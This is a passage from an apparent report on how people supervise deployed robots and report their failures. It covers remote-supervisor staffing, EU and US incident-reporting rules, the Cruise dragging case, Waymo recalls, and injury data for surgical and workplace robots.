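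A hospital can estimate a suitable ratio if it knows how often its carts need help. Suppose each cart sends a request once every four hours, and a technician needs three minutes on average to deal with it. Forty carts would then keep the technician busy half the time. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely, standard queueing formulas give these average waits:

| Carts per technician | Share of time busy | Average wait before help begins |
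|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 60 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 27 minutes |

Adding 12 carts to a group of 60 triples the wait. Pooling technicians is more efficient. If two technicians shared 80 carts, the average wait would be only one minute. These calculations assume that the carts need help independently. If a fire alarm stops 40 carts at once, a single technician needs two hours to help them all. Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco. So many cars requested confirmation at the same time that some had to wait and held up traffic.

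Supervisors' work also changes over time. In a letter, Motional, another driverless car company, put the share of remote interactions that concern unusual stationary obstacles at about 90% in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. As software improves, supervisors get less practice with the problems they were trained for, and the remaining requests may be harder. A hospital that trained its technicians when the carts arrived would need to retrain them after major updates.

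An attentive supervisor can also give a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan to check whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

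The senator's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars reject dangerous advice, and it does, at least for advice about the car's surroundings. The lack of a US driving licence or a slow connection, which the office also asks about, seems an unlikely explanation because the agent worked in Michigan and the car was standing still. Requiring a second person to agree before a car drives on would be a better safeguard, since an unnecessary wait does much less harm than passing a bus full of children.

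Remote supervisors are also too slow to prevent most collisions. Waymo gives a typical delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction for its US centres. If a technician had the same connection and took one second to react, a cart moving at one metre per second would travel 1.3 metres before it began to brake and another half a metre before it stopped. To prevent a collision, the technician would already have to be looking at the right picture and notice the patient when the cart was at least 1.8 metres away.

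Human supervisors are more useful after an incident than before it. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo car hit a student at low speed in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. A hospital technician could likewise send a nurse to an injured patient and keep the robot cart from driving off.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, the person closest to the machine is often the easiest to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, a human with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

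One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, which many people blamed on mistakes in the control room. The staff believed that an open valve was closed because an indicator light had gone out. The light showed only whether the valve had received power to open, not its position. The staff did make mistakes, but they were relying on a misleading indicator that someone else had designed.

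The Tempe crash fits her description in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber, which had removed the second crew member and disabled the carmaker's emergency braking, was not criminally liable. They later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. But Vasquez had more control than the comparison suggests, since she could have watched the road. Someone who neglects a task they could have done deserves some of the blame, even if their employer made the neglect more likely.

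Organisations that run robots can't claim to be helpless, because they control how the robots are used and supervised. The hospital decides how many carts each technician supervises, whether the technician also answers the telephone, how fast the carts go and which corridors they use. If it assigns 72 carts to one person to save a salary, it is responsible for the 27-minute waits. The 2019 EU expert group's idea of a frontend operator, the party that mainly decides on a technology's use, is also based on this control.

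The hospital can make meaningful choices only if it has the information it needs. A manufacturer could write in the manual that "the hospital must supervise the carts at all times" while knowing that no hospital could do so and that its own monitor misses reflections. The hospital, like the technician, would then have a duty it couldn't fulfil. If the manufacturer instead disclosed how often carts need help and which failures raise no alert, the hospital could decide how many technicians to employ and where to let the carts run.

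The technicians also need to know what they are responsible for. The hospital could, for example, make each of them responsible for answering alerts within two minutes and for stopping any cart that a nurse reports as dangerous. It should not hold them responsible for a collision that raised no alert and that they had no other way to notice.

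## When must a robot failure be reported, and to whom?

When a robot cart knocks someone down, the people on the ward can help the victim and stop that cart. But other hospitals that run carts with the same software learn of the danger only if someone tells them.

### From the ward to the authority

Suppose a cart hits a visitor, who falls and breaks a hip. The bumper registers the contact and the remote supervisor gets an alarm. The ward takes the cart out of use, writes down the time, the place, the cart's number and the witnesses' names, and saves the log before the cart overwrites it. The hospital sends this record to the manufacturer. An engineer there triages the event by judging how serious it was, whether other carts could have the same fault and which laws require a report. The manufacturer then reports to an authority if it has to, and warns the other hospitals.

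The manufacturer should issue the warning without waiting for the report, because the warning protects people most directly. If a fault makes a fleet's carts hit someone every three days on average, a manufacturer that takes 15 days to report it and warns nobody in the meantime can expect about five more collisions.

Many events go unreported at the first step, when hospital staff have to write them down. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared medical records with hospitals' incident reports and found that staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. In about six out of ten cases, they hadn't considered the event reportable. Information is also lost at later steps. The US General Accounting Office estimated in 1986 that fewer than 1% of the problems with medical devices in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in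 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

Neither figure concerns robots, and a cart can do better because it reports contacts automatically. But it can't report near misses that its software fails to detect, so the hospital depends on nurses to report them. Suppose nurses record 14% of these events, and each of the four later steps (notice, triage, report and warning) passes on 80% of what it receives. About 6 events in 100 would then lead to a warning. Making one of the later steps perfect would raise that to 7, while getting nurses to record half of the events would raise it to 20. A reporting button on the cart may therefore help more than improving the authority's form.

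### What Article 73 counts as a serious incident

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
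- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, issued for comment in September 2025, explains these terms. Serious harm to health includes an injury that requires a hospital stay or impairs a part of the body, even temporarily, so a broken hip counts but a bruise normally does not. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the thing for its purpose, and the damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. A cart that wrecks an ultrasound machine would therefore cause a serious incident, but one that scratches its casing would not.

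Under the draft, indirect causes also count if the harm would not have happened without the malfunction. One of its examples is a system that misreads a scan, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. By the same reasoning, a cart that breaks down in front of a lift and delays an emergency team could cause a serious incident.

The draft guidance excludes incidents that result from unexpected mistakes by users. This could hide design faults. For example, a nurse may press the wrong button because two buttons look alike. EU medical device law treats mistakes caused by a device's ergonomic features as incidents, and the final guidance would be better if it did the same.

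### The deadlines and the fallback duty

Providers must report an incident as soon as they have established that the AI system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, they must report as soon as they suspect a causal link, and within 10 days. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for "widespread infringements", which harm the shared interests of people in several EU countries. A provider that doesn't yet know enough may send an incomplete report and add the rest later.

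The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before making any change to the system during the investigation that could affect a later search for the cause. The European Commission counts software updates, replaced parts and altered log files among such changes. If the article applied to the cart, the manufacturer could still correct the steering model quickly, but it would have to inform the authority first and would be wise to keep a copy of the old version.

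Under the draft, a deployer such as a hospital that identifies a serious incident has 24 hours to tell the provider, and must then tell the importer or distributor and the authority. If the hospital can't reach the provider, the provider's duties pass to the hospital. The draft treats a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours.

This fallback prevents a bankrupt or silent manufacturer from blocking a report. The hospital can describe the accident and preserve the cart, but it still can't do the manufacturer's work of inspecting and correcting the model. A small manufacturer whose office closes on Friday evening could also trigger the fallback every weekend. The final version should specify whether an automatic reply counts as an answer, which the draft leaves open.

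The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. After the consultation, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). In late July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the Commission had not yet published the final version. The draft shows how the Commission reads the article, but it is not binding.

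### Which robots the article reaches today

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it almost certainly covers no robot yet, because it is limited to high-risk systems and the European Union has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as identifying people by their faces, which a police robot could do, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

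Even then, the article will directly require injury reports for few robots. For medical robots, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law already covers injuries. It does not cover drones or road vehicles. The draft guidance still includes machinery, but Regulation 2026/1744 has since removed machinery from the article's direct scope. Until the Commission adds equivalent requirements to machinery law, it is unclear which deadlines the manufacturer of a high-risk cart will have to meet. It is also unclear whether the fallback duty will still apply, because the article that imposes it on deployers is not among those to be carried over.

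### The other reporting rules

Several older laws that don't mention AI require reports about robots. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have also had to report security problems in connected products since 11 September 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Provider, or the deployer if it can't reach the provider | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
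| EU Market Surveillance Regulation | Reason to believe that a product presents a risk | Manufacturer in the EU, or otherwise usually its importer or representative | Market surveillance authority | None in days |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or severe security incident | Manufacturer | National computer security team and the EU agency ENISA, through one platform | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for an incident |
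| EU Medical Device Regulation | Incident that led, or might have led, to death or serious deterioration of health | Manufacturer | National medical device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| US medical device rules, manufacturers | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | Manufacturer | FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |
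| US medical device rules, hospitals | Death or serious injury | Hospital | Manufacturer, and also the FDA for a death | 10 working days |
| US crash reporting order, as amended in June 2025 | Crash during or just after automated driving | Companies named in the order | Vehicle regulator NHTSA | 5 days for the gravest crashes; monthly for lesser ones with driverless systems |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Defect that could create a substantial hazard, or unreasonable risk of serious injury | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer | Consumer Product Safety Commission | 24 hours, normally after no more than 10 working days of investigation |
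| US workplace rules | Worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Employer | Workplace safety agency OSHA | 8 hours for a death; 24 hours for the rest |
| British workplace rules (RIDDOR) | Deaths and listed injuries, including some to visitors | Employer or whoever controls the premises | Health and Safety Executive or local authority | Without delay, then a report within 10 days |

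In the EU, national law sets the thresholds and deadlines for reporting workers' accidents. The crash reporting order counts a crash among the most serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

### A broken hip and a near miss

The visitor's broken hip triggers few of these duties. Five of the ten rules in the table don't apply because the cart isn't a medical device, a road vehicle or a consumer product. The Cyber Resilience Act would require the manufacturer to send a warning within 24 hours if an attacker had steered the cart into her, but it would require nothing if the learned model had made the mistake by itself.

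In the United States, the hospital doesn't have to report the accident to OSHA, because the visitor isn't an employee. If the cart had put a nurse in hospital, it would have had to report that within 24 hours. In Great Britain, the hospital must report the accident, because a broken hip is on the list of reportable injuries to visitors on hospital premises. In the EU, the manufacturer or its importer must inform the authority if it has reason to believe that the cart presents a risk. That duty has no fixed deadline and depends on the firm's own judgement of whether the risk is acceptable. The same accident can therefore lead to an official report within days in Manchester but none in Munich or Chicago, unless a local rule or a contract requires one.

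Now suppose a porter grabs the cart and stops it just short of the visitor. The model has failed in the same way, but Britain doesn't require a report because nobody is hurt and this kind of near miss isn't on its list of dangerous occurrences. Nobody would have to call OSHA either, even if the person in front of the cart had been a nurse. Article 73 would not apply in 2028, since it requires actual harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could have caused harm.

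Duties that depend on a danger instead of an injury still apply. The manufacturer or importer has to inform the EU authority if it believes the cart presents a risk. If the robot were a medical device, EU rules would require its manufacturer to report an event that might have led to serious harm, and US rules would require it to report a malfunction likely to cause such harm. The US hospital would no longer have to report anything. The remaining duties fall mainly on manufacturers, which didn't see the near miss, while the people who saw it have no legal duty to tell them. The contract between hospital and manufacturer therefore has to require the hospital to report near misses to the manufacturer.

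If hospitals had to report every near miss to an authority, 200 hospitals that each recorded six trips a month on which a cart had too little room to brake would send it 1,200 reports a month about one normally functioning fleet. The authority would learn more from monthly totals, with individual reports only for new kinds of failure and for cases in which a person had to intervene.

### What Cruise left out

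A company can also meet a reporting deadline and still leave out the most important fact. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The taxi braked but hit the woman and stopped with her underneath.

The taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Because it was designed to clear the road after such an impact, the taxi tried to pull over and dragged the woman about six metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over would have been a reasonable minimum-risk manoeuvre after a minor side impact, but was dangerous with a person under the car.

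Cruise had video of the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's representatives planned to show officials the video and let them draw their own conclusions. They didn't point out the dragging, and in some meetings a poor internet connection made the video hard to follow. California's vehicle department later maintained that it had seen only the part up to the first stop.

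Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were worse. At the time, the crash reporting order required an initial report within one day and an update after ten days. Cruise's initial report described the collision but left out the attempt to pull over and the dragging, and so did the update. Cruise also gave journalists an incomplete account, which emphasised that a human driver had hit the woman first.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operation throughout the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November. The financial penalties came in 2024:

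| Authority | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million, with extra reporting duties and a corrective plan |
| US Department of Justice | False report intended to influence a federal investigation, which Cruise admitted | $500,000, under an agreement that deferred prosecution |

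The penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a robotaxi business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did the business far more harm. General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition, so the closure cannot be attributed solely to the sentences missing from the reports.

In this case, the sensors, log and internal alarm worked well enough, but people left out information when they decided what to report. The 2025 amendment extended the reporting limit from one day to five, which gives companies more time to establish the facts, but Cruise already had the decisive fact on the first morning. The omission would have been much harder if the form had required a description of every movement of the vehicle from just before first contact until its final stop. A hospital's accident form should include the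 same requirement, since a cart can also keep rolling after a collision.

### Why people keep quiet

Fear of liability can discourage manufacturers from reporting faults, because an injured person's lawyer may use a report to show that the manufacturer knew about the fault. Some laws reduce this fear. US medical device rules provide that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, and a firm that reports a consumer product may deny that the product is defective. These rules don't prevent a court from considering what the firm knew and when. Nor should they, because a firm could then ignore a danger and later escape responsibility by reporting it.

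Concern about reputation can distort a report even when a company intends to make one. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had focused on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. The law firm also criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. A company could reduce this risk by having its safety team, rather than its press office, make the final decision on what goes into an official report.

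Unclear thresholds affect honest people most. A nurse may wonder whether a cart brushing a patient's sleeve counts as an incident. A manufacturer may wonder whether it is "aware" of a serious incident when it has received a complaint but hasn't examined the log. Article 73 helps the manufacturer by letting it send an incomplete report. A hospital could help the nurse with a simple rule, such as reporting every time a cart touches someone or someone has to jump aside or stop it. The safety team can sort the reports afterwards.

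### Confidential reporting in aviation

The aviation sector set up a system for reporting near misses after an accident that an earlier warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

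The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the FAA could also punish them, so the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA still collects them through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin attendants describe what happened and give their names. NASA's analysts can phone them with questions, and they remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a danger is urgent, NASA alerts those who can correct it.

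The reports are confidential but not anonymous, so that analysts can phone the person who filed them. The FAA may not use them to punish people, except for accidents and crimes. Someone who broke a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a penalty if they reported the event within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report that nurses lack, because a nurse who sees a cart malfunction has no licence at stake. A hospital would have to encourage reporting by making reports quick to file and telling staff what changed as a result.

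EU law requires certain aviation occurrences to be reported, generally within 72 hours, and also encourages voluntary reports. It protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment by their employers, but not those who acted deliberately or with gross disregard for an obvious risk.

A similar system for robots would need a body that neither sells robots nor punishes the people who use them. It could accept reports from nurses, technicians and remote supervisors, ask the manufacturer for the matching log, and send a warning to every site with the same model and software version. The warning could omit the nurse's name, and usually the hospital's, but it would have to name the manufacturer so that hospitals know whether it concerns their carts. Confidentiality would therefore encourage staff to report but would do much less to encourage manufacturers, so compulsory reporting is more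 important for manufacturers.

The hardest objection to answer is that secrecy could deprive injured people of evidence. This matters little for near misses, because nobody has been hurt and nobody has a claim. It could matter more if the same fault later injures someone, who would want to prove that the manufacturer had been warned. The system could deal with this by keeping the reporter's identity secret, but not whether or when the manufacturer received the warning. Aviation rules already withdraw much of the protection after an actual injury, and a robot scheme should do the same for the cart's log.

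## What have incident data from robots in use revealed?

Recall filings, crash reports and injury records can show whether monitoring finds failures that testing missed. Driverless taxis provide the best evidence because they cover millions of miles a week and their makers must report safety defects to NHTSA.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi fleet in the United States and has issued at least eight recalls since early 2024. Waymo owns the cars and has often finished updating their software before filing the recall.

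| Failure | How it came to light | Vehicles | From first known event to fix | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged the path of a towed truck | Two collisions, December 2023 | 444 | 32 days | No later recall for this fault |
| Hit a utility pole | One collision, May 2024 | 672 | About two weeks | No later recall for this fault |
| Hit chains and gates | 16 collisions from 2022; NHTSA investigated in May 2024 | 1,212 | Two to three years | No later recall for this fault |
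| Passed stopped school buses | Waymo's monitoring, a television station and a school district, autumn 2025 | 3,067 | 56 days | No; NHTSA is investigating |
| Drove into a flooded road | One event, April 2026 | 3,791 | Restrictions the same day; no final fix when Waymo filed in May | Disputed |
| Entered freeway construction zones | Waymo's safety committee, then also a widely shared video, spring 2026 | 3,871 | 79 days | No; similar events from October |
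| Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 events, October and November 2026 | 4,488 | No fix yet; freeway driving stopped | An update on 6 November failed within days |
| Misread police directing traffic | One collision, 2026 | 4,488 | Update finished on 6 November | Too early to tell |

Testing had missed all of these failures, or had not shown them clearly enough to prevent the software's release. The towed truck also illustrates a risk specific to fleets. Quartz reports that a second Waymo car hit the same truck a few minutes after the first. Two cars with identical software are much more likely than two human drivers to make the same mistake.

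Waymo responded within weeks when one of its cars hit a utility pole, although it was the only such crash and nobody was hurt. It took far longer to address collisions with chains and gates. Waymo knew of 16 of these between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused an injury, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025). When NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024, it had 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations, gathered from mandatory crash reports and public sources. Waymo released the corrected software that November. The individual crashes were therefore on record well before anyone publicly acted on the pattern.

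### The school buses

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school bus fault came with a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles the month before, but those miles were driven with earlier versions, so they were no evidence about the new fault.

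Waymo and outsiders noticed at almost the same time that Waymo cars were driving past stopped school buses. Waymo's field monitoring identified a car that passed a bus on 22 September. A television station in Atlanta showed video of another car, or possibly the same one, passing a bus that day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation in October, lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The cars had hit nothing, and the crash reporting order covers only crashes, so NHTSA depended on journalists for its first case.

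The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of self-driving cars illegally passing school buses, Michigan Public (2025) reports. Cameras on the outside of a bus are well suited to detecting these violations because they work independently of the car's software, which may record an ordinary trip if it wrongly classified the pass as allowed.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault. But Austin officials pointed to at least three more incidents after that date, according to The Washington Times (2025). The January 2026 case, in which a car passed a bus after a remote agent's wrong answer, also happened after the update. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed this bus, so five human drivers did the same. This doesn't excuse the car, but it means that Waymo's violations need to be compared with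 those of human drivers.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA had found that most of the known school bus incidents happened after the update. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

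Both statements can be true, and neither gives a rate. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and close to a year has passed since then. If there had been 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 11 in the next 50, most would have happened after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 80%. Schools were also looking for violations by then, which would raise the later count. The later incidents do show that the update did not solve the whole problem.

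Whether a fix has worked also depends on what it was supposed to fix. The update addressed one reason for driving on, the software's assessment that the car was blocking the bus. The January car drove on because a person gave it a wrong answer. An engineer who tracks causes would record this as a new fault, although the danger to a child stepping off the bus is the same.

### Floods and closed lanes

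On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding, and four days later it decided on a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because the software detected the water but responded badly, a runtime monitor that looks for unfamiliar images might have raised no alarm.

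Construction zones provide the clearest case of a fix that failed. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken countermeasures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to the freeways on 25 June.

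Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes, but three cars drove into a coned-off construction area a few days later, according to the recall filing described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing recurring incursions despite earlier corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. It told reporters that none of the closed-lane events had led to a collision or injury.

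Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that by the summer Waymo had made the same mistake three times, with the buses, the floods and the construction zones. Each time, he says, it introduced a quick fix, kept driving and then had further incidents. He adds that the recalls came only after prominent news stories, though he concedes that this doesn't prove the stories caused them. The flood recall doesn't fit the point about news stories well, since Waymo's filing lists a single event and a decision within four days.

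Koopman is more persuasive about the construction zones. He thinks Waymo should have investigated in depth after the first car on 11 April, rather than waiting for five more. Waiting for a pattern makes sense when an event could be chance, but a car driving past closure signs at speed is not such an event. Waymo had already recalled its whole fleet after a single collision with a utility pole. Events in November, after he wrote, strengthen his case.

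Other companies' records are similarly mixed. In August 2025, a robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, turned too widely into an oncoming lane. Zoox searched its data and by December had found 62 cases of vehicles crossing the centre line or stopping in the way near junctions. It then recalled 332 vehicles, before any of these cases had led to a crash. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for an update meant to make drivers using its Autopilot system pay more attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query after learning of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.

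### What crash totals leave out

NHTSA published the first totals from its crash reporting order in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems and 392 of cars with driver assistance. Teslas accounted for 273 of the 392.

Tesla had far more of these cars on the road than other carmakers, and many of them sent crash data to the company automatically, so its higher crash count does not show that its system was the most dangerous. Other carmakers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. A manufacturer that fits good sensors and reads its data will therefore look worse in such a table than one that does neither. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare companies. Comparisons over time are also unreliable, because the June 2025 amendment ended the duty to report some less serious crashes.

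The totals also don't account for how much the robots were used. The number of vehicles in Waymo's recalls rose from 444 to 4,488 in under three years, so its crash count could have risen tenfold without any change in the cars' safety. Waymo publishes its mileage, which The American Bazaar (2026) put at more than 170 million autonomous miles in June 2026. The company also compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives its latest figure as 95% fewer serious crashes.

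That difference is large, and a few closed lanes are not a good reason to ignore it, but it doesn't settle every safety question. Even if nobody had died in 170 million miles, the true death rate could, by the rule of three, be as high as about 1.8 per 100 million miles, compared with about 1.2 for all US traffic. An average can also hide a specific fault, since a fleet that rarely injures anyone may still handle school buses badly.

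Waymo's failures to stop for school buses should be measured as a share of its cars' encounters with stopped buses, not per mile. The company received 12 citations in seven weeks, when its cars were driving about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. But a car can pass a stopped school bus only if it meets one, and it gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer is there. Waymo is probably the only party able to count the encounters.

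### Surgical robots

Surgical robots have a much longer record. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh and colleagues examined reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013 and found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in about 15% of the reports, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in about 9%. In about 10%, the team had to interrupt the operation to restart the robot, continue without it or postpone.

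Unlike the crash totals, these counts can be converted into rates, because the researchers could estimate how many operations took place. Deaths and injuries stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures from 2007 on, even as the number of reports rose sharply. Heart, chest, head and neck operations had more than twice the rate of gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used robots most. More practice in those two fields may explain part of the difference, but heart, chest, head and neck operations are also harder and the patients often sicker.

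The study covers past incidents and provides little evidence about learned software. Nearly all the reports concerned the da Vinci system, in which a surgeon controls the instruments from a console. A report of a death doesn't establish that the robot caused it. The number of malfunction reports also depended partly on how the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, reported them, since it changed its practice in 2012 and filed many more afterwards.

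In *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications* (2015), Cooper and colleagues searched news stories and court records and found eight cases that companies had reported to the FDA late, inaccurately or not at all. Such a search finds only patients who went to a journalist or a lawyer, so it can't show how many reports are missing.

In 2022, Pagani and colleagues studied FDA reports on joint-replacement robots and found that unexpected movement of the robot's arm was among the most common problems. In February 2026, a Reuters investigation examined TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. TruDi isn't a robot, but its maker added machine learning when it was already on sale, so there are reports from before and after the change. The FDA had received eight reports in about three years before the change and at least 100 in the years since. The manufacturer says there is no credible evidence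 of a causal link. The reports aren't enough to settle this, because they don't show how many more operations used the system or whether the machine-learning component was at fault.

### Robots at work

Most fatal robot accidents at work have involved industrial arms. Layne, of the US institute for workplace safety research, found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017 in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States* (2023). Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the deaths. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

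Maintenance is dangerous because people have to go inside the robot's safety fence. A technician clearing a jam or looking for a fault may have to work next to an arm that still has power, with some of its protective devices switched off. OSHA has long warned that programming, testing and setup carry the same risk. A monitoring plan that covers only normal operation would therefore miss much of the danger.

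Mobile robots tend to injure different parts of the body than stationary ones. Sanders and colleagues analysed 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 with mobile robots mostly caused fractures of the legs and feet, so the example of the hospital cart and the patient's foot is realistic. These numbers are certainly too low, because employers have to report only the most severe injuries, the database leaves out most states that run their own safety programmes, and a search for the word "robot" misses any report that calls the machine a cart or a conveyor.

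### Humanoid robots

Many videos show incidents involving humanoid robots, but there are hardly any official findings. No safety authority appears to have published an investigation of a humanoid injuring a member of the public in 2025 or 2026. The lack of published investigations is only weak evidence that humanoids are safe, because few of them work near the public and near misses normally don't trigger a report.

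A video from 2025 shows a Unitree H1 robot hanging from a crane and starting to thrash violently while people back away. Its owner, the robot-fighting company REK, said its staff had run a whole-body control policy while the robot's feet weren't touching the ground. If so, this was a simple case of distribution shift, because the policy was trained to keep a standing robot upright and had no floor to push against. In March 2026 a video from a restaurant in Cupertino, California, showed staff struggling to hold a dancing humanoid that was scattering tableware. The restaurant said the robot had not malfunctioned but was too close to a table. No independent party has checked either account.

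Lawsuits contain more detail, but a complaint presents only one side. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that it dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and denies his claims. If the door incident happened as he describes, it was the kind of near miss that a company should record, and the public learned of it only through the lawsuit.

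### Was learned software at fault?

Most of these records don't show whether a learned component contributed to the incident. A death in Layne's data may involve an arm that repeated stored movements, and the FDA's reports rarely identify the software component that failed. Even Waymo left the recall form's field for the cause empty for the school buses, the floods and the construction zones. Its description of the school bus defect mentions a new method of predicting what other road users will do, which is very probably a learned model, but Waymo doesn't say so in the filing. Koopman asks whether a move towards learning the whole driving task has made faults harder to correct, but nobody outside the company can tell from the filings.

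The missing information affects the remedy. If a programmer wrote a bad rule about blocking buses, correcting the rule may be enough. If a learned model misjudges what buses will do, retraining it may move the error to a situation nobody has tested. A reporting form could ask for the software version, the date of the last update and whether a learned component contributed to the event. The manufacturer usually knows the version and update date on the day of the accident. Determining whether a learned component contributed can take weeks of log analysis, and if the manufacturer bought a closed model from a supplier, it may never find out.

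## Who is liable when monitoring is missing, fails or is ignored?

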